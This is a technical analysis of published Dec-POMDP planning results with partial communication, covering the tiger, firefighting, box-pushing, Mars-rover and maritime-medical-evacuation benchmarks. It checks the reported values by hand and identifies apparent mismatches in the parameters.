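The values for an accuracy of 0.75 match the published semi-decentralised values, and those for 0.85 match the published centralised ones, all six to five decimal places. Both columns describe teams that share everything they need, and the "semi-decentralised" team does worse only because its members hear less accurately. The difference of 25.8 between them at horizon 10 therefore doesn't measure the effect of communication. Neither does the difference of 19.5 between the decentralised and semi-decentralised columns, which combines the benefit of full sharing with the harm from poorer hearing. The mismatch in accuracy is easy to miss because the three columns are still in the expected order.

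A team that always shares after both agents listen does as well as one that shares at every stage. In an optimal shared plan, listening together is the only joint action that produces information about the tiger. When the agents open a door together, both know that the problem has reset, and the sounds that follow carry no information. They have nothing useful to exchange until they listen again, and then they share at once, so at every decision they have the same belief as a central controller.

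If one exchange in four failed, the value would be lower than with full sharing. At an accuracy of 0.75 and horizon 2, for example, it would be 3.03 instead of 5.375. The semi-decentralised column must therefore come from a model in which sharing never fails after both agents listen.

The mismatch may have arisen because someone entered the intended sharing probability of 0.75 as the hearing accuracy, but the published numbers alone aren't enough to confirm this. The public code repository, *RSSDA* by mahdial-husseini, includes a script for the tiger problem and a program that checks results against some of the paper's values. A simple way to find out would be to run the tiger script with each combination of hearing accuracy and sharing probability.

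The mismatch also affects the comparison of running times. The semi-decentralised run at horizon 10 was much faster than the decentralised one, but it solved a fully shared problem, so its speed isn't evidence that occasional sharing makes planning easier.

Full sharing is very valuable here. At an accuracy of 0.85, each additional stage eventually adds about 6.5 to the centralised value, which reaches roughly 640 over 100 stages. For agents that cannot share, Koops and colleagues' best plan over the same 100 stages has a value of 170.9, and they prove that no plan for such agents can exceed 206.4.

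### The effect of one failed exchange in four

A fair comparison would use the same hearing accuracy for all three regimes. With an accuracy of 0.85 and a sharing probability of 0.75, the optimal semi-decentralised value is hard to calculate exactly, because an agent might do well to act on its own readings after several failed exchanges. But we can find lower and upper bounds that are fairly close together.

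The lower bound comes from a simple plan. The agents listen until an exchange succeeds. If their pooled readings then favour one side, they open the opposite door together; otherwise, they listen again. At horizon 10, this plan has a value of about 50.2, so the optimal plan's value must be at least that high.

The upper bound assumes that an exchange never fails twice in a row, which can only help the team. After a single failure, the agents should listen again, because listening gives the best immediate reward and keeps the most information for later. The next exchange then gives them two rounds of readings. There is a 52% chance that both rounds favoured the same side, a 38% chance that exactly one round favoured a side, and a 10% chance that the agents are back to an even belief.

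Let $B_r$ be the value of this easier problem with $r$ stages left and an even belief. For $r \ge 5$,

$$B_r = -2 + 0.75\,(13.325 + 0.745\,B_{r-2} + 0.255\,B_{r-1}) + 0.25\,(15.21 + 0.902\,B_{r-3} + 0.098\,B_{r-2}).$$

The first bracket covers a successful exchange, where 13.325 is $qG$, the average reward from opening a door when the readings agree. The second bracket covers a failed exchange followed by another round of listening. The average reward from opening rises to 17.21 because the agents have more readings, but listening again subtracts another 2. Starting from $B_2 = 7.11$, $B_3 = 12.31$ and $B_4 = 17.90$, the recursion gives an upper bound of about 52.9 at horizon 10.

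| Horizon | Never share | Simple plan, 75% sharing | Upper bound, 75% sharing | Always share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.2 | 39.1 | 41.3 | 47.7 |
| 9 | 15.6 | 44.6 | 47.1 | 53.5 |
| 10 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 60.5 |

At horizon 10, the optimal semi-decentralised plan therefore closes between 77% and 83% of the gap, almost twice the 43% implied by the published columns. Sharing three times out of four gives slightly more than three quarters of the benefit of constant sharing because the agents can still use the readings from failed exchanges.

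The agents learn nothing about the tiger from a failed exchange, since failure is equally likely whichever door it is behind. A successful exchange also confirms that both agents were listening, so neither has just reset the problem without the other's knowledge. The simple plan doesn't need this confirmation, because its agents only open doors together.

### The later results at horizons 10 to 20

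In June 2026, Al-Husseini and Singh published new results for SDec-Tiger, testing the approximate version of RS-SDA* and their own method, SDecMCTS. SDecMCTS samples possible futures to build a shared plan, then derives local rules for periods without contact. The semi-decentralised results are averages over 128 runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Horizon | Approximate RS-SDA* | SDecMCTS | Centralised |
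|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.26 (0.86) | 60.46 (2.39) | 60.51 |
| 12 | 73.61 (2.85) | 71.60 (3.09) | 73.39 |
| 15 | 94.76 (3.09) | 92.10 (3.64) | 92.67 |
| 20 | 120.94 (4.46) | 121.04 (4.23) | 125.19 |

At horizon 10, approximate RS-SDA* averages 60.26, while the exact algorithm's published semi-decentralised value is 34.72. An approximate plan can't be better than an optimal plan for the same problem, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, so the two publications must have used different settings.

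The full-sharing recursion at an accuracy of 0.85 reproduces all four centralised values. Every semi-decentralised average is within one standard error of the corresponding centralised value, as expected if the agents shared after every joint listening. If they shared with a probability of 0.75, the expected reward at horizon 10 could not exceed about 52.9, more than eight standard errors below 60.26. The two regimes' similar results in these tests are therefore not evidence that a team can cope with failed exchanges.

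Al-Husseini and Singh also tested Dec-MCTS, a sampling method in which each agent builds its own search tree and the agents communicate at fixed intervals. It averaged 22.83 at horizon 10 and 30.71 at horizon 20, with standard errors of 6.33 and 10.78. They attribute the low scores to the fixed schedule, which doesn't use the opportunities to share that the agents' actions create. But Dec-MCTS also searches differently from the other methods, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the schedule.

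The reported decentralised value at horizon 10 is 13.57, below the known optimum of 15.18. It equals the value of three three-stage rounds, 15.57, minus 2 for an extra stage of listening. The optimal plan uses the extra stage to make one of the rounds longer. Measuring the benefit of sharing against 13.57 would therefore overstate it by 1.61 points, which the agents could gain without communicating if they planned better.

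## Firefighting and box pushing: sharing that adds nothing and sharing that adds everything

Al-Husseini and colleagues also test a firefighting problem and a box-pushing problem. Occasional sharing achieves the same value as never sharing in the firefighting problem, and the same value as always sharing in the box-pushing problem.

| Problem | Horizon | Decentralised | Semi-decentralised | Centralised | Gap between never and always sharing |
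|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | 3 | −5.737 | −5.737 | −5.723 | 0.014 |
| Firefighting | 4 | −6.579 | −6.579 | −6.519 | 0.060 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.070 | −7.070 | −6.981 | 0.089 |
| Box pushing | 3 | 66.08 | 66.81 | 66.81 | 0.73 |
| Box pushing | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 | 0.96 |
| Box pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 | 1.36 |

The gain from centralisation is small in both firefighting and box pushing. At horizons 4 and 5, it is about 1% of the centralised value in each problem, although such percentages depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Al-Husseini and colleagues call the benefits "negligible" in firefighting, but present box pushing as a problem where partial centralisation leads to complete information sharing.

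### Two firefighters and three houses

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, introduced the firefighting problem. Two agents face a row of three houses, and at each stage each agent chooses a house to go to. Every house has a fire level of 0, 1 or 2, and all levels are equally likely at the start. The team loses one point per fire level per stage, counted after the agents have acted. The fires change as follows:

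| Situation at a house | Change in its fire level |
|---|---|
| No agent, a neighbouring house on fire | Rises by one with probability 0.8 |
| No agent, on fire, no neighbouring house on fire | Rises by one with probability 0.4 |
| One agent, a neighbouring house on fire | Falls by one with probability 0.6 |
| One agent, no neighbouring house on fire | Falls by one |
| Two agents | Falls to zero |

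A house that isn't burning can catch fire only from a neighbour. Each agent observes only whether there are flames at its own house, and it observes flames with probability 0.2 at fire level 0, 0.5 at level 1 and 0.8 at level 2. The 27 combinations of fire levels and 16 combinations of agent positions, including the starting position outside the houses, give 432 states.

In the semi-decentralised version, the agents share their histories only when they fight the fire at the same house.

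Values for this problem can be compared only between programs that encode it the same way. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) uses a version with 54 states and obtains different optimal values from those of Oliehoek and colleagues.

### How much an observation is worth

The best plan at horizon 3 first sends one agent to the middle house and the other to house 3, at one end of the row. If the second agent observes flames, it stays there; otherwise it moves to house 1, at the other end.

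The rules are simple enough to check this choice by hand, assuming that a house with an agent in it can't catch fire. After the first stage, the expected fire levels are 1.40 at house 1, 0.57 at the middle house and 0.51 at house 3. The next table gives the second agent's two main options. Each number shows how much the agent's presence at a house lowers the expected total fire level after the next stage, if its partner stays in the middle.

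| Observation at house 3 | Stay at house 3 | Move to house 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flames | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| No flames | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The numbers are consistent with the published plan. Although house 1 has the worst fire on average, staying at house 3 can be slightly better because the fire at house 1 is already at the highest level more than half the time, and then it can't get any worse.

The observation also makes little difference. An agent that ignored it and always moved to house 1 would lower the expected fire level by 0.87, while an agent that used it would lower the level by 0.88. Since an agent's own observation is worth only about 0.01 at this point, learning its partner's is unlikely to be worth much more. Neither agent has been to house 1, which has the worst fire, so even their pooled observations give very little information about it.

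Oliehoek and colleagues' search results suggest the same thing. At horizon 4, their program evaluated 516,587,229 partial policies whether its optimistic estimates assumed immediate sharing or sharing one stage late. For the tiger problem, where pooled observations are very valuable, assuming the delay reduced the number from about 560 million to 301 million.

### Sharing at the wrong place

The gap is small because the value of information is low, but this doesn't explain why occasional sharing closes none of it. That is related to where the agents can share.

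When both agents are at the same house, they put its fire out. Both know that its fire level is now zero, so they learn nothing from their newest observations, and any flames they observe there are false alarms. The agents also exchange older observations, which may come from different houses, but some of these are out of date by then.

Meeting also leaves two houses unattended. If both agents start at the middle house, the expected total fire level after the first stage is 2.80, compared with 2.48 if they split up as in the best plan. This difference of 0.32 is more than three times the benefit of constant sharing over all five stages. The agents recover some of the loss later, because the middle house can no longer be burning, but the equal values show that no plan with a meeting does better overall than the best plan without sharing.

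Both explanations therefore play a part. To separate their effects, a researcher could keep the fires as they are and let the agents share when they're at neighbouring houses. The best opening move would then let them share immediately. Any improvement would come from the new sharing condition, but at horizon 5 it could not exceed 0.089.

Information may be worth more over longer horizons. *Distribution over Beliefs for Memory Bounded Dec-POMDP Planning* (2012) reports that, with four houses over 50 stages, a team that could see every fire level would lose 35.81 in total, while the best plan found for separate agents lost 97.43. The fully informed team would lose the same amount over 100 stages, because fires can't restart once they are all out, but separate agents can't be sure that every fire is out.

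The difference of about 62 is only an upper limit on the benefit of sharing, because seeing every fire level is better than pooling two unreliable observations, and a better search might have found a better plan for separate agents. Another planner's plan for the same problem lost 183.06. Even so, the results at horizons 3 to 5 don't show that communication is useless in firefighting in general.

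### Two robots and a heavy box

Seuken and Zilberstein introduced box pushing as a planning benchmark in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012, first presented in 2007) because the usual test problems had only two observations per agent. They based it on an older robotics task in which robots have to cooperate to move a box too heavy for one.

*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes the standard layout, a grid four squares wide and three high. The two robots start in the bottom corners, facing each other. The middle row contains a small box at each end and a large box between them, and the top row is the goal. One robot can push a small box, but the large box moves only if both push at once.

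Each robot can turn left, turn right, move forward or stay. Moves and turns succeed with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays as it was. Each robot then sees what is directly in front of it: an empty square, a wall, the other robot, a small box or the large box. These observations are always correct. The problem has 100 states.

The team earns 100 for the large box and 10 for each small one. It loses 0.1 per robot at every stage, and 5 whenever a robot runs into a wall or a box it can't move. When any box reaches the goal, everything returns to the starting position. In the semi-decentralised version, the robots share their histories when both are on marked squares.

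### One failed turn

At horizon 3, the best plan is for both robots to move forward, turn towards the large box and push it. If both moves succeed, the robots end up side by side and see each other, so they know without sending a message that they are in position.

After the robots try to turn, one that sees the large box knows that its own turn worked, but not whether its partner's did. Without sharing, it should push, because its partner is ready 90% of the time and the possible reward of 100 is far larger than the penalty of 5 for pushing alone. With sharing, it can wait if its partner is still facing the wrong way.

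If a robot fails to move forward, it remains below a small box and can turn and push that instead. Its own observations are enough for this. The possible outcomes are as follows, with rewards for the last stage before subtracting the running penalty:

| Result of moving and turning | Probability | Reward without sharing | Reward with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move, both turn | 65.61% | 100 | 100 |
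| Both move, one turns | 14.58% | −5 | 0 |
| Both move, neither turns | 0.81% | 0 | 0 |
| One moves, the other turns to a small box | 16.20% | 10 | 10 |
| One moves, the other fails to turn | 1.80% | 0 | 0 |
| Neither moves | 1.00% | 18 on average | 18 on average |

Subtracting 0.6 for the three stages gives an expected total of 66.081 without sharing and 66.81 with it, exactly the published values. All of the 0.729 gap comes from the second row, where a robot pushes the large box alone. One exchange just before the push prevents this mistake, so further exchanges would add nothing.

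The robots can avoid the mistake only if they share after turning, when they are on the two squares below the large box, so both squares must be marked as allowing sharing.

A robot still in its corner may have observations it hasn't shared, but its partner doesn't need them to choose the best action. Equal values therefore don't mean that the robots share everything they observe, though Al-Husseini and colleagues' phrase "complete information sharing" might suggest that they do.

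Most of the team's value comes from choosing the two policies together in advance. If each robot turned to its small box and pushed it, they would earn only about 19 over three stages. Neither robot could improve this by changing its policy alone, because one robot can't move the large box. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, show how a planner that improves one policy at a time can get stuck this way. In their example, two agents earn 2 with one pair of actions and 6 with another, but get −10 if only one of them switches. Planning the switch for both agents avoids this without any communication during execution.

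### A value above the limit

The published values for box pushing don't quite match the written rules. At horizon 4, the robots can deliver the large box at most once, because delivery takes three stages and they then have to start again. No plan could therefore be worth more than 99.2 after the running penalty, but the published centralised value is 99.556.

The calculation for horizon 3 matches the published values only because it assumes that every push by a robot in position earns the full reward, although the written rules allow a push to fail. Seuken and Zilberstein's original result at horizon 2 is also consistent with this assumption. Each robot turns to its small box with probability 0.9 and then pushes it, for an expected total of $2 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.4 = 17.6$.

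This pattern doesn't explain the value at horizon 4. Even if every push succeeded, the limit of 99.2 would still apply. If the robots could collect the 100 for a failed push and then try again, even a simple shared plan would be worth about 106, well above the published optimum. The discrepancy is unexplained. It doesn't affect the comparison between regimes as long as all three use the same program, but the values aren't a reliable guide to how often the robots deliver boxes.

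The gap may be larger over longer horizons. Koops and colleagues calculate that a team with full knowledge of the state would earn 2,628.1 over 100 stages. Their best plan for separate robots earns 2,433.5, so constant sharing could improve on that plan by at most 8%.

### Why sharing can make the search faster

The two problems have opposite effects on running time. These are the times in seconds:

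| Problem | Horizon | Decentralised | Semi-decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Firefighting | 5 | 29 | 49 | 37 |
| Box pushing | 4 | 18 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Box pushing | 5 | out of memory | 1 | 1 |

In box pushing, sharing makes the optimistic estimates more accurate. They are based on the assumption that the robots will coordinate after turning, and in the semi-decentralised problem the robots can. The best plan's score therefore hardly falls as the search fills it in, so the search rarely needs to go back and try alternatives.

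The assumption of constant sharing is false for separate robots, and an estimate based on it is up to 1.36 too high at horizon 5. The search therefore also has to extend many other partial policies, some of which may differ from the best plan only in what the robots do after an unlikely failure.

The box-pushing times still exaggerate the difference between the problems. Koops and colleagues solved the decentralised case at horizon 5 in six seconds, so the memory failure was partly a result of the chosen settings.

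In firefighting, the possibility of sharing adds work to the search without improving the plan. The search has to cover additional joint decisions for the histories with sharing and rule out plans that use these exchanges. Clustering helps less here because unreliable observations can lead to many different beliefs.

### What the two benchmarks can test

Sharing information adds nothing in Firefighting, so a planner that reports a semi-decentralised value above the decentralised one (−7.070 at horizon 5) is wrong. This makes the problem a useful check for false gains from sharing. It can't test whether a planner uses communication well, because a planner that ignored all shared information would still find the optimal value.

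Box pushing has the reverse weakness, because a planner that wrongly assumed constant sharing would still calculate the correct semi-decentralised value at all three horizons. Box pushing can test whether a planner uses an exchange at the right moment, but not whether the planner correctly handles long periods without contact. Results on either problem can't resolve the doubts about RS-SDA*'s estimates for teams that lose contact and later regain it, because later contact adds nothing in firefighting and the robots in box pushing already match the centralised value.

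Box pushing would be more demanding with a small change to the marked squares that let the robots share only in their two starting corners. They would lose contact on the way to the large box and could no longer warn each other about a failed turn, so the semi-decentralised value at horizon 3 would fall back to 66.08.

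## Mars rovers: the same task with three placements of the meeting points

Al-Husseini and colleagues test three versions of a Mars rover problem that differ only in where the rovers can share information. The values for never sharing and always sharing are the same in all three, so any difference in the results must come from where sharing is allowed.

### Two rovers and four sites

*Achieving Goals in Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato and Zilberstein, 2009) introduced the task. Two rovers move around a two-by-two grid with one research site in each square. Two are survey sites, where a single rover should take a sample. The other two are drill sites, where both rovers should drill at the same time.

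At each stage, a rover can move north, south, east or west, take a sample, or drill. It then observes which square it is in and whether a rover has already experimented there, so there are eight possible observations. There are 16 combinations of rover positions and 16 combinations of finished and unfinished sites, so the problem has 256 states.

Both papers describe the rewards only in words:

| Experiment | Reward |
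|---|---|
| Both rovers drill a drill site together | Large and positive |
| A rover samples a survey site | Small and positive |
| A rover samples a drill site | Small and positive |
| A rover drills a survey site, which ruins it | Large and negative |
| A rover experiments at a finished site | Small and negative |

Even the wrong experiment finishes a site. When all four sites are finished, the problem resets.

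Amato and Zilberstein tested one version in which moves always succeed and another in which a rover sometimes stays where it was. If moves never failed, each rover could work out its partner's position from the partner's policy, so communication would add nothing. Al-Husseini and colleagues don't mention failed moves in their description, but constant sharing raises the value in their results, so they must have used the version with failures.

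### Working out the rewards

The missing numbers can be inferred from the published values. For the version without failures, Amato and Zilberstein give a known optimum of 31.3809 over an infinite horizon with a discount factor of 0.9. Exactly this value results if the rovers repeat a five-stage tour:

1. They start together on a drill site and drill it, for 6.
2. They move to different survey sites, at a penalty of 0.1 each.
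3. They each take a sample, for 2 each.
4. They move to the other drill site, again at a penalty of 0.1 each.
5. They drill it together for 6, and the problem resets.

The drill sites must therefore be diagonally opposite, with both survey sites next to each of them.

Two further assumptions reproduce Al-Husseini and colleagues' centralised values: each move fails with probability 0.1, and sampling a drill site earns 2. At horizon 4, the rovers drill the first site and set off for different survey sites. If both arrive, they move on without sampling, because drilling together earns more than two samples. If both then reach the second drill site, they drill it for 6. Otherwise each rover samples the site it is on, for a total of 4. With two stages left, this plan is worth

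$$-0.2 + 0.81 \times 6 + 0.19 \times 4 = 5.42.$$

If only one rover reaches its survey site on the first attempt, there is no time for a second joint drill, and the rovers can expect 3.59 from working separately. If neither does, they can expect 3.38. The total is

$$6 - 0.2 + 0.81 \times 5.42 + 0.18 \times 3.59 + 0.01 \times 3.38 = 10.8702,$$

which is the published value. The same method gives 14.38556 at horizon 5, where the rovers have time to take both samples on the way, and 20.06706 at horizon 6, where a team without delays can finish the tour and drill again after the reset. Both match the published values to five decimal places.

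The reward for one rover drilling a drill site alone can't be inferred from these values, because a central controller never needs to have a rover do that. The decentralised values depend on that reward, so they can't be checked in the same way.

### Three places to talk

The three sharing conditions are:

- **Right side:** the rovers share when both are on the right side of the grid and at least one of the four sites is unfinished.
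- **Survey sites:** they share when both are on or next to the same survey site and nobody has surveyed it yet.
- **Drill sites:** they share when both are on or next to the same drill site and nobody has drilled it yet.

Al-Husseini and colleagues describe the last two as beacons. Finishing the work at a site switches its beacon off, so a rover that takes a sample earns a reward of 2 but may lose contact with its partner. On the right side, the rovers can keep sharing until they have finished all four sites, but only when they are in the correct place.

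The percentages in this table are the share of the gap closed between never and always sharing:

| Sharing condition | Horizon 4 | Horizon 5 | Horizon 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10.181 | 13.267 | 18.623 |
| Survey sites | 10.546 (53%) | 13.267 (0%) | 18.623 (0%) |
| Right side | 10.181 (0%) | 14.290 (91%) | 20.064 (99.8%) |
| Drill sites | 10.870 (100%) | 14.386 (100%) | 20.062 (99.6%) |
| Always | 10.870 | 14.386 | 20.067 |

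The gap grows from 0.69 at horizon 4 to 1.12 at horizon 5 and 1.44 at horizon 6. At horizon 6, choosing the drill sites over the survey sites therefore adds almost as much value as having constant contact instead of none.

### Why the drill sites work best

Drilling is the only job that needs both rovers in the same place. A rover can sample a survey site without knowing where its partner is. At a drill site, it needs to know whether its partner has arrived, because it should drill if the partner is there and take a sample if not.

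The drill-site beacon covers the squares where the rovers need this information. Just before the second joint drill, each rover is normally on the drill site or on a survey site next to it. If one rover is still stuck at the start, the two are out of contact, and the other rover can infer from the silence that its partner has been delayed. Drilling switches the beacon off, but by then the rovers no longer need it. If they have also taken both samples, the problem resets and puts them back together.

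At horizon 6, the published value is only 0.00538 below the centralised one. A hand calculation gives the same difference if contact depends on where the rovers were before their latest move, as in Al-Husseini and colleagues' value formula. The program therefore seems to use this timing for sharing.

Suppose a rover fails to move twice and reaches its survey site with only two stages left. It was out of range before this move, so it doesn't know where its partner is. Usually the partner is already at the drill site, and the late rover should sample there at its survey site. But if the partner is still at the other survey site, both should head for the drill site. Sampling in that case lowers the expected reward by 1.62. This happens with a probability of about 0.33%, so the overall expected loss is $0.00332 \times 1.62 \approx 0.0054$.

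At horizons 4 and 5, the same timing leads to no loss, again as published. All three drill-site values therefore fit the written rule.

### Why the survey sites stop helping

In the survey-site version, sharing helps at horizon 4 but, surprisingly, not when the rovers have more time. Al-Husseini and colleagues don't discuss this result. The most likely reason is that the rovers switch off the beacons just before they need them.

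At horizon 4, the rovers don't have time to take both samples and still drill the second site together. In the best plan, they pass through the survey sites without sampling, so the beacons stay on. At horizon 5, they have just enough time for both samples. They take them at the third stage, which switches off both beacons, and then have to meet at the drill site without communicating.

Leaving one survey site unfinished to stay in contact would lose the rovers more than it gained. Even with perfect communication, a team that reached both survey sites on time but left one unsampled at the third stage could expect a total reward of at most 12.99, while rovers that never share information can expect 13.27. At horizon 6, leaving a site unfinished also delays the reset and the chance to drill again for a reward of 6.

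This explains why the gain should be small, but not why it is exactly zero. If one rover is delayed, its survey site may still be unfinished near the end, and contact there should help a little.

The published values at horizon 4 also look too low for the written conditions. For example, both rovers can pass through the same survey site on their way to the second drill site. Under the survey-site condition, they can then share at every point where it matters, and the plan is worth 10.85, but the published optimum is 10.55. If they use the survey site on the right side, the plan is worth almost as much under the right-side condition, but the published optimum is 10.18, no better than never sharing.

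The program may use a narrower list of sharing states than the paper describes, or the search may have missed these plans. Printing the sharing states during a run would show which explanation is right. Until then, the results for the drill sites are much more reliable than those for the other two conditions, and the 0% for the right side at horizon 4 isn't good evidence that sharing there is useless.

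### A slow search for no gain

At horizon 6, RS-SDA* also took much longer under the survey-site condition (143 seconds) than under the other two conditions (2 seconds each) or with constant sharing (3 seconds).

Temporary contact may also be a cause, along with ineffective clustering, because the algorithm's estimates assume that contact lasts. With drill-site beacons, that assumption is nearly true, so the estimates are close to the final value. With survey-site beacons, the estimate can start near 20.07, although the best plan found has a value of only 18.62. The search then has to extend many plans that look good only because it hasn't yet accounted for the loss of contact.

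### Longer horizons on the right side

Al-Husseini and Singh extend the right-side version to horizon 10, using the same planners as in their tiger tests. The numbers in brackets are standard errors.

| Horizon | Never share | Dec-MCTS | Approximate RS-SDA* | SDecMCTS | Always share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20.90 | 15.40 (0.67) | 21.17 | 20.19 (0.56) | 21.17 |
| 8 | 22.48 | 17.56 (1.15) | 23.65 | 23.34 (0.27) | 23.65 |
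| 9 | 24.31 | 19.04 (1.00) | 25.21 | 25.03 (0.30) | 25.70 |
| 10 | 26.31 | 21.85 (1.11) | 28.28 | 27.41 (0.54) | 28.61 |

Approximate RS-SDA* closes the whole gap at horizons 7 and 8, about 65% of it at horizon 9, and 86% at horizon 10. The drop at horizon 9 may come from the planner rather than the sharing condition. The values for never sharing could also be slightly low, as the one for the tiger problem was.

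The gap between never sharing and always sharing shrinks from 1.44 at horizon 6 to 0.27 at horizon 7, then grows to 2.30 at horizon 10. The drop at horizon 7 is probably due to the spare stage. Six stages are just enough for a full tour and one more joint drill, so a single failed move can spoil the plan. With a seventh stage, a rover can wait at the drill site for a delayed partner, so the team needs contact less. The benefit of communication therefore depends on how tight the schedule is, as well as on where the rovers can communicate.

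At all four horizons, Dec-MCTS does 4.5 to 5.5 points worse than never sharing. Communication can't lower the value of an optimal plan, so this shortfall must come from the search, not the fixed schedule.

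## Maritime medical evacuation: sharing when one has arrived and the other has not

The first four test problems are older benchmarks to which Al-Husseini and colleagues added sharing rules. They designed the fifth, MaritimeMEDEVAC, together with its sharing rule. In it, a medical aircraft and a transport boat must pick up a patient together and then deliver the patient to a hospital together.

The setting comes from *Semi-Markovian Planning to Coordinate Aerial and Maritime Medical Evacuation Platforms* (Al-Husseini, 2025), which studied evacuations that use a ship as an exchange point for patients. In simulation, the best policy with such exchange points did 35% better than the best policy without them. The project also included a mock transfer with the US Army, using a manikin, two helicopters and a ship under way south of Oahu. The benchmark is much simpler, with one aircraft, one boat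 and one patient on a grid of 16 squares.

### The task and the sharing rule

The patient is at square (1,1) of a four-by-four grid and the hospital is at (3,3), four moves away. Each agent can be on any of the 16 squares and the patient is either on board or not, which gives $16 \times 16 \times 2 = 512$ states. At each stage, an agent chooses one of three actions:

- **Advance:** move one square towards the current target, which is the patient before the pickup and the hospital afterwards. This works with probability 0.95 for the aircraft and 0.85 for the boat.
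- **Wait:** stay on the same square.
- **Exchange:** try to pick up or deliver the patient. A joint attempt with both agents at the site works with probability 0.95.

Each agent then observes only whether it is at its current target. It can't see its partner. A successful pickup changes the target to the hospital, so both agents can tell it worked when they observe that they are no longer at their target.

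| Event | Reward to the team |
|---|---|
| Every stage | −0.3 |
| Exchange away from both sites | −1 |
| Pickup or delivery attempted by one agent alone | −6 |
| Joint pickup | +5 |
| Joint delivery | +12 |

Before the pickup, the agents share their histories only when the aircraft has reached the patient at (1,1) and the boat is one square away at (1,0). After the pickup, they share only when either agent has reached the hospital and the other is one square away at (3,2). They therefore can't communicate when both are at the patient.

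The written rules don't give the starting squares. A hand calculation reproduces the published centralised values at horizons 6 to 8 to five decimal places if we assume that both agents start one move from the patient, with the boat at (1,0), and that the team earns the +5 and +12 only when the exchange works.

### One pickup, step by step

Suppose the aircraft is waiting at the patient and the boat is at (1,0). They are in contact, so each knows both positions. Under the plan, the aircraft keeps waiting while the boat advances.

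If the boat's move fails, it is still at (1,0) and contact continues. If the move works, the boat is at the patient and contact stops. The aircraft can therefore be certain that the boat has arrived when it loses contact. The boat knows that the aircraft is there too, because the aircraft was there during their last contact and the plan told it to wait. If both now attempt the exchange, the expected immediate reward is

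$$0.95 \times 5 - 0.3 = 4.45.$$

An aircraft that ignored the silence would have to rely on the boat's 85% chance of arriving. For such an aircraft, the expected immediate reward of an attempt is

$$0.85 \times 0.95 \times 5 - 0.15 \times 6 - 0.3 \approx 2.84.$$

The first of these two numbers applies only after the boat has arrived, so they don't directly give the value of the inference. An aircraft that uses the silence attempts the exchange 85% of the time and waits otherwise, so its expected value before the boat moves is $0.85 \times 4.45 - 0.15 \times 0.3 \approx 3.74$. The inference is worth 0.90, which is the 15% chance of a solo attempt times its penalty of 6.

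Silence is much less informative for a boat that hasn't been in contact. There are four possible outcomes when both agents make their first move:

| After the first move | Probability | Contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Both are at the patient | 80.75% | No |
| Only the aircraft is there | 14.25% | Yes |
| Only the boat is there | 4.25% | No |
| Neither is there | 0.75% | No |

If the aircraft is at the patient and has no contact, it knows that the boat is there too. A boat at the patient never has contact, whether or not the aircraft has arrived, so it can only rely on the aircraft's 95% chance of having moved. If the boat attempts the exchange and is still at its target afterwards, it can't tell whether a joint exchange failed or it made the attempt alone, because the two are almost equally likely (4.04% and 4.25%).

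### Why the regimes separate at horizon 7

The values at horizons 6 to 8 are from Al-Husseini and colleagues' exact algorithm. Those at horizons 9 and 10 are from Al-Husseini and Singh, who used the approximate version of RS-SDA* for the semi-decentralised team.

| Horizon | Decentralised | Semi-decentralised | Centralised | Gap between never and always sharing | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
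| 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0.016 | 91% |
| 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 3.35 | 92% |
| 8 | 8.03 | 10.61 | 10.88 | 2.85 | 91% |
| 9 | 10.79 | 12.74 | 13.01 | 2.22 | 88% |
| 10 | 12.15 | 13.35 | 13.61 | 1.46 | 82% |

Al-Husseini and colleagues report that the semi-decentralised team reaches about 96% of the centralised value at horizon 7. At that horizon, the team closes 92% of the gap.

The full task takes at least seven stages: one move to the patient, the pickup, four moves to the hospital and the delivery. With six stages or fewer, the team can only pick up the patient, and it has enough time for agents without a radio to wait until both have almost certainly arrived. In their best plan at horizon 6, they first attempt the pickup at stage 5, when both are at the patient with a probability of 99.95%, and try again at stage 6 if necessary. This plan earns 3.18, compared with $5 - 6 \times 0.3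 = 3.2$ for a perfect pickup.

At horizon 7, delivery becomes possible, but only if every move and both exchanges work the first time. The probability of this is

$$(0.95 \times 0.85)^5 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.31.$$

With constant sharing, the team earns $5 - 7 \times 0.3 = 2.9$ from an almost certain pickup and $0.31 \times 12 \approx 3.72$ from the chance of a delivery, for a total of 6.62.

Agents without a radio can no longer afford to wait. To have any chance of a delivery, they must attempt the pickup at stage 2, when there is an 18.5% chance that exactly one of them has arrived. If the pickup works, which it does 76.7% of the time, they face the same problem at the hospital. At stage 7, both are there with probability 42.5%, and exactly one is there with probability 48.6%. Their best plan is therefore worth about

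$$2.9 - 0.185 \times 6 + 0.767 \times (0.425 \times 0.95 \times 12 - 0.486 \times 6) \approx 3.27.$$

This is only slightly better than the 2.90 they could earn by waiting, picking up the patient safely and never attempting a delivery. The chance of a delivery adds so little because of the solo attempts, a mistake that contact can prevent.

Adding an eighth stage gives each separated agent five stages for its four moves after a pickup at stage 2. This raises the chance that both reach the hospital in time for the last stage from 43% to 82%. Their value rises from 3.27 to 8.03, and the gap begins to shrink. As in the Mars problem, communication helps most when the schedule has no room for a delay.

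### What the semi-decentralised team still loses

The semi-decentralised value stays 0.26 to 0.27 below the centralised one from horizon 7 to horizon 10. Almost all of this gap comes from the boat's first attempt at the pickup. The boat has a 4.25% chance of being alone at stage 2, and the penalty is 6, so the expected loss is 0.255. The boat accepts this risk at horizon 7 because waiting would give up the chance of a delivery.

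The share of the gap closed falls from 92% to 82% because the gap gets smaller while this loss stays about the same. The approximate planners may also slightly affect the last two percentages.

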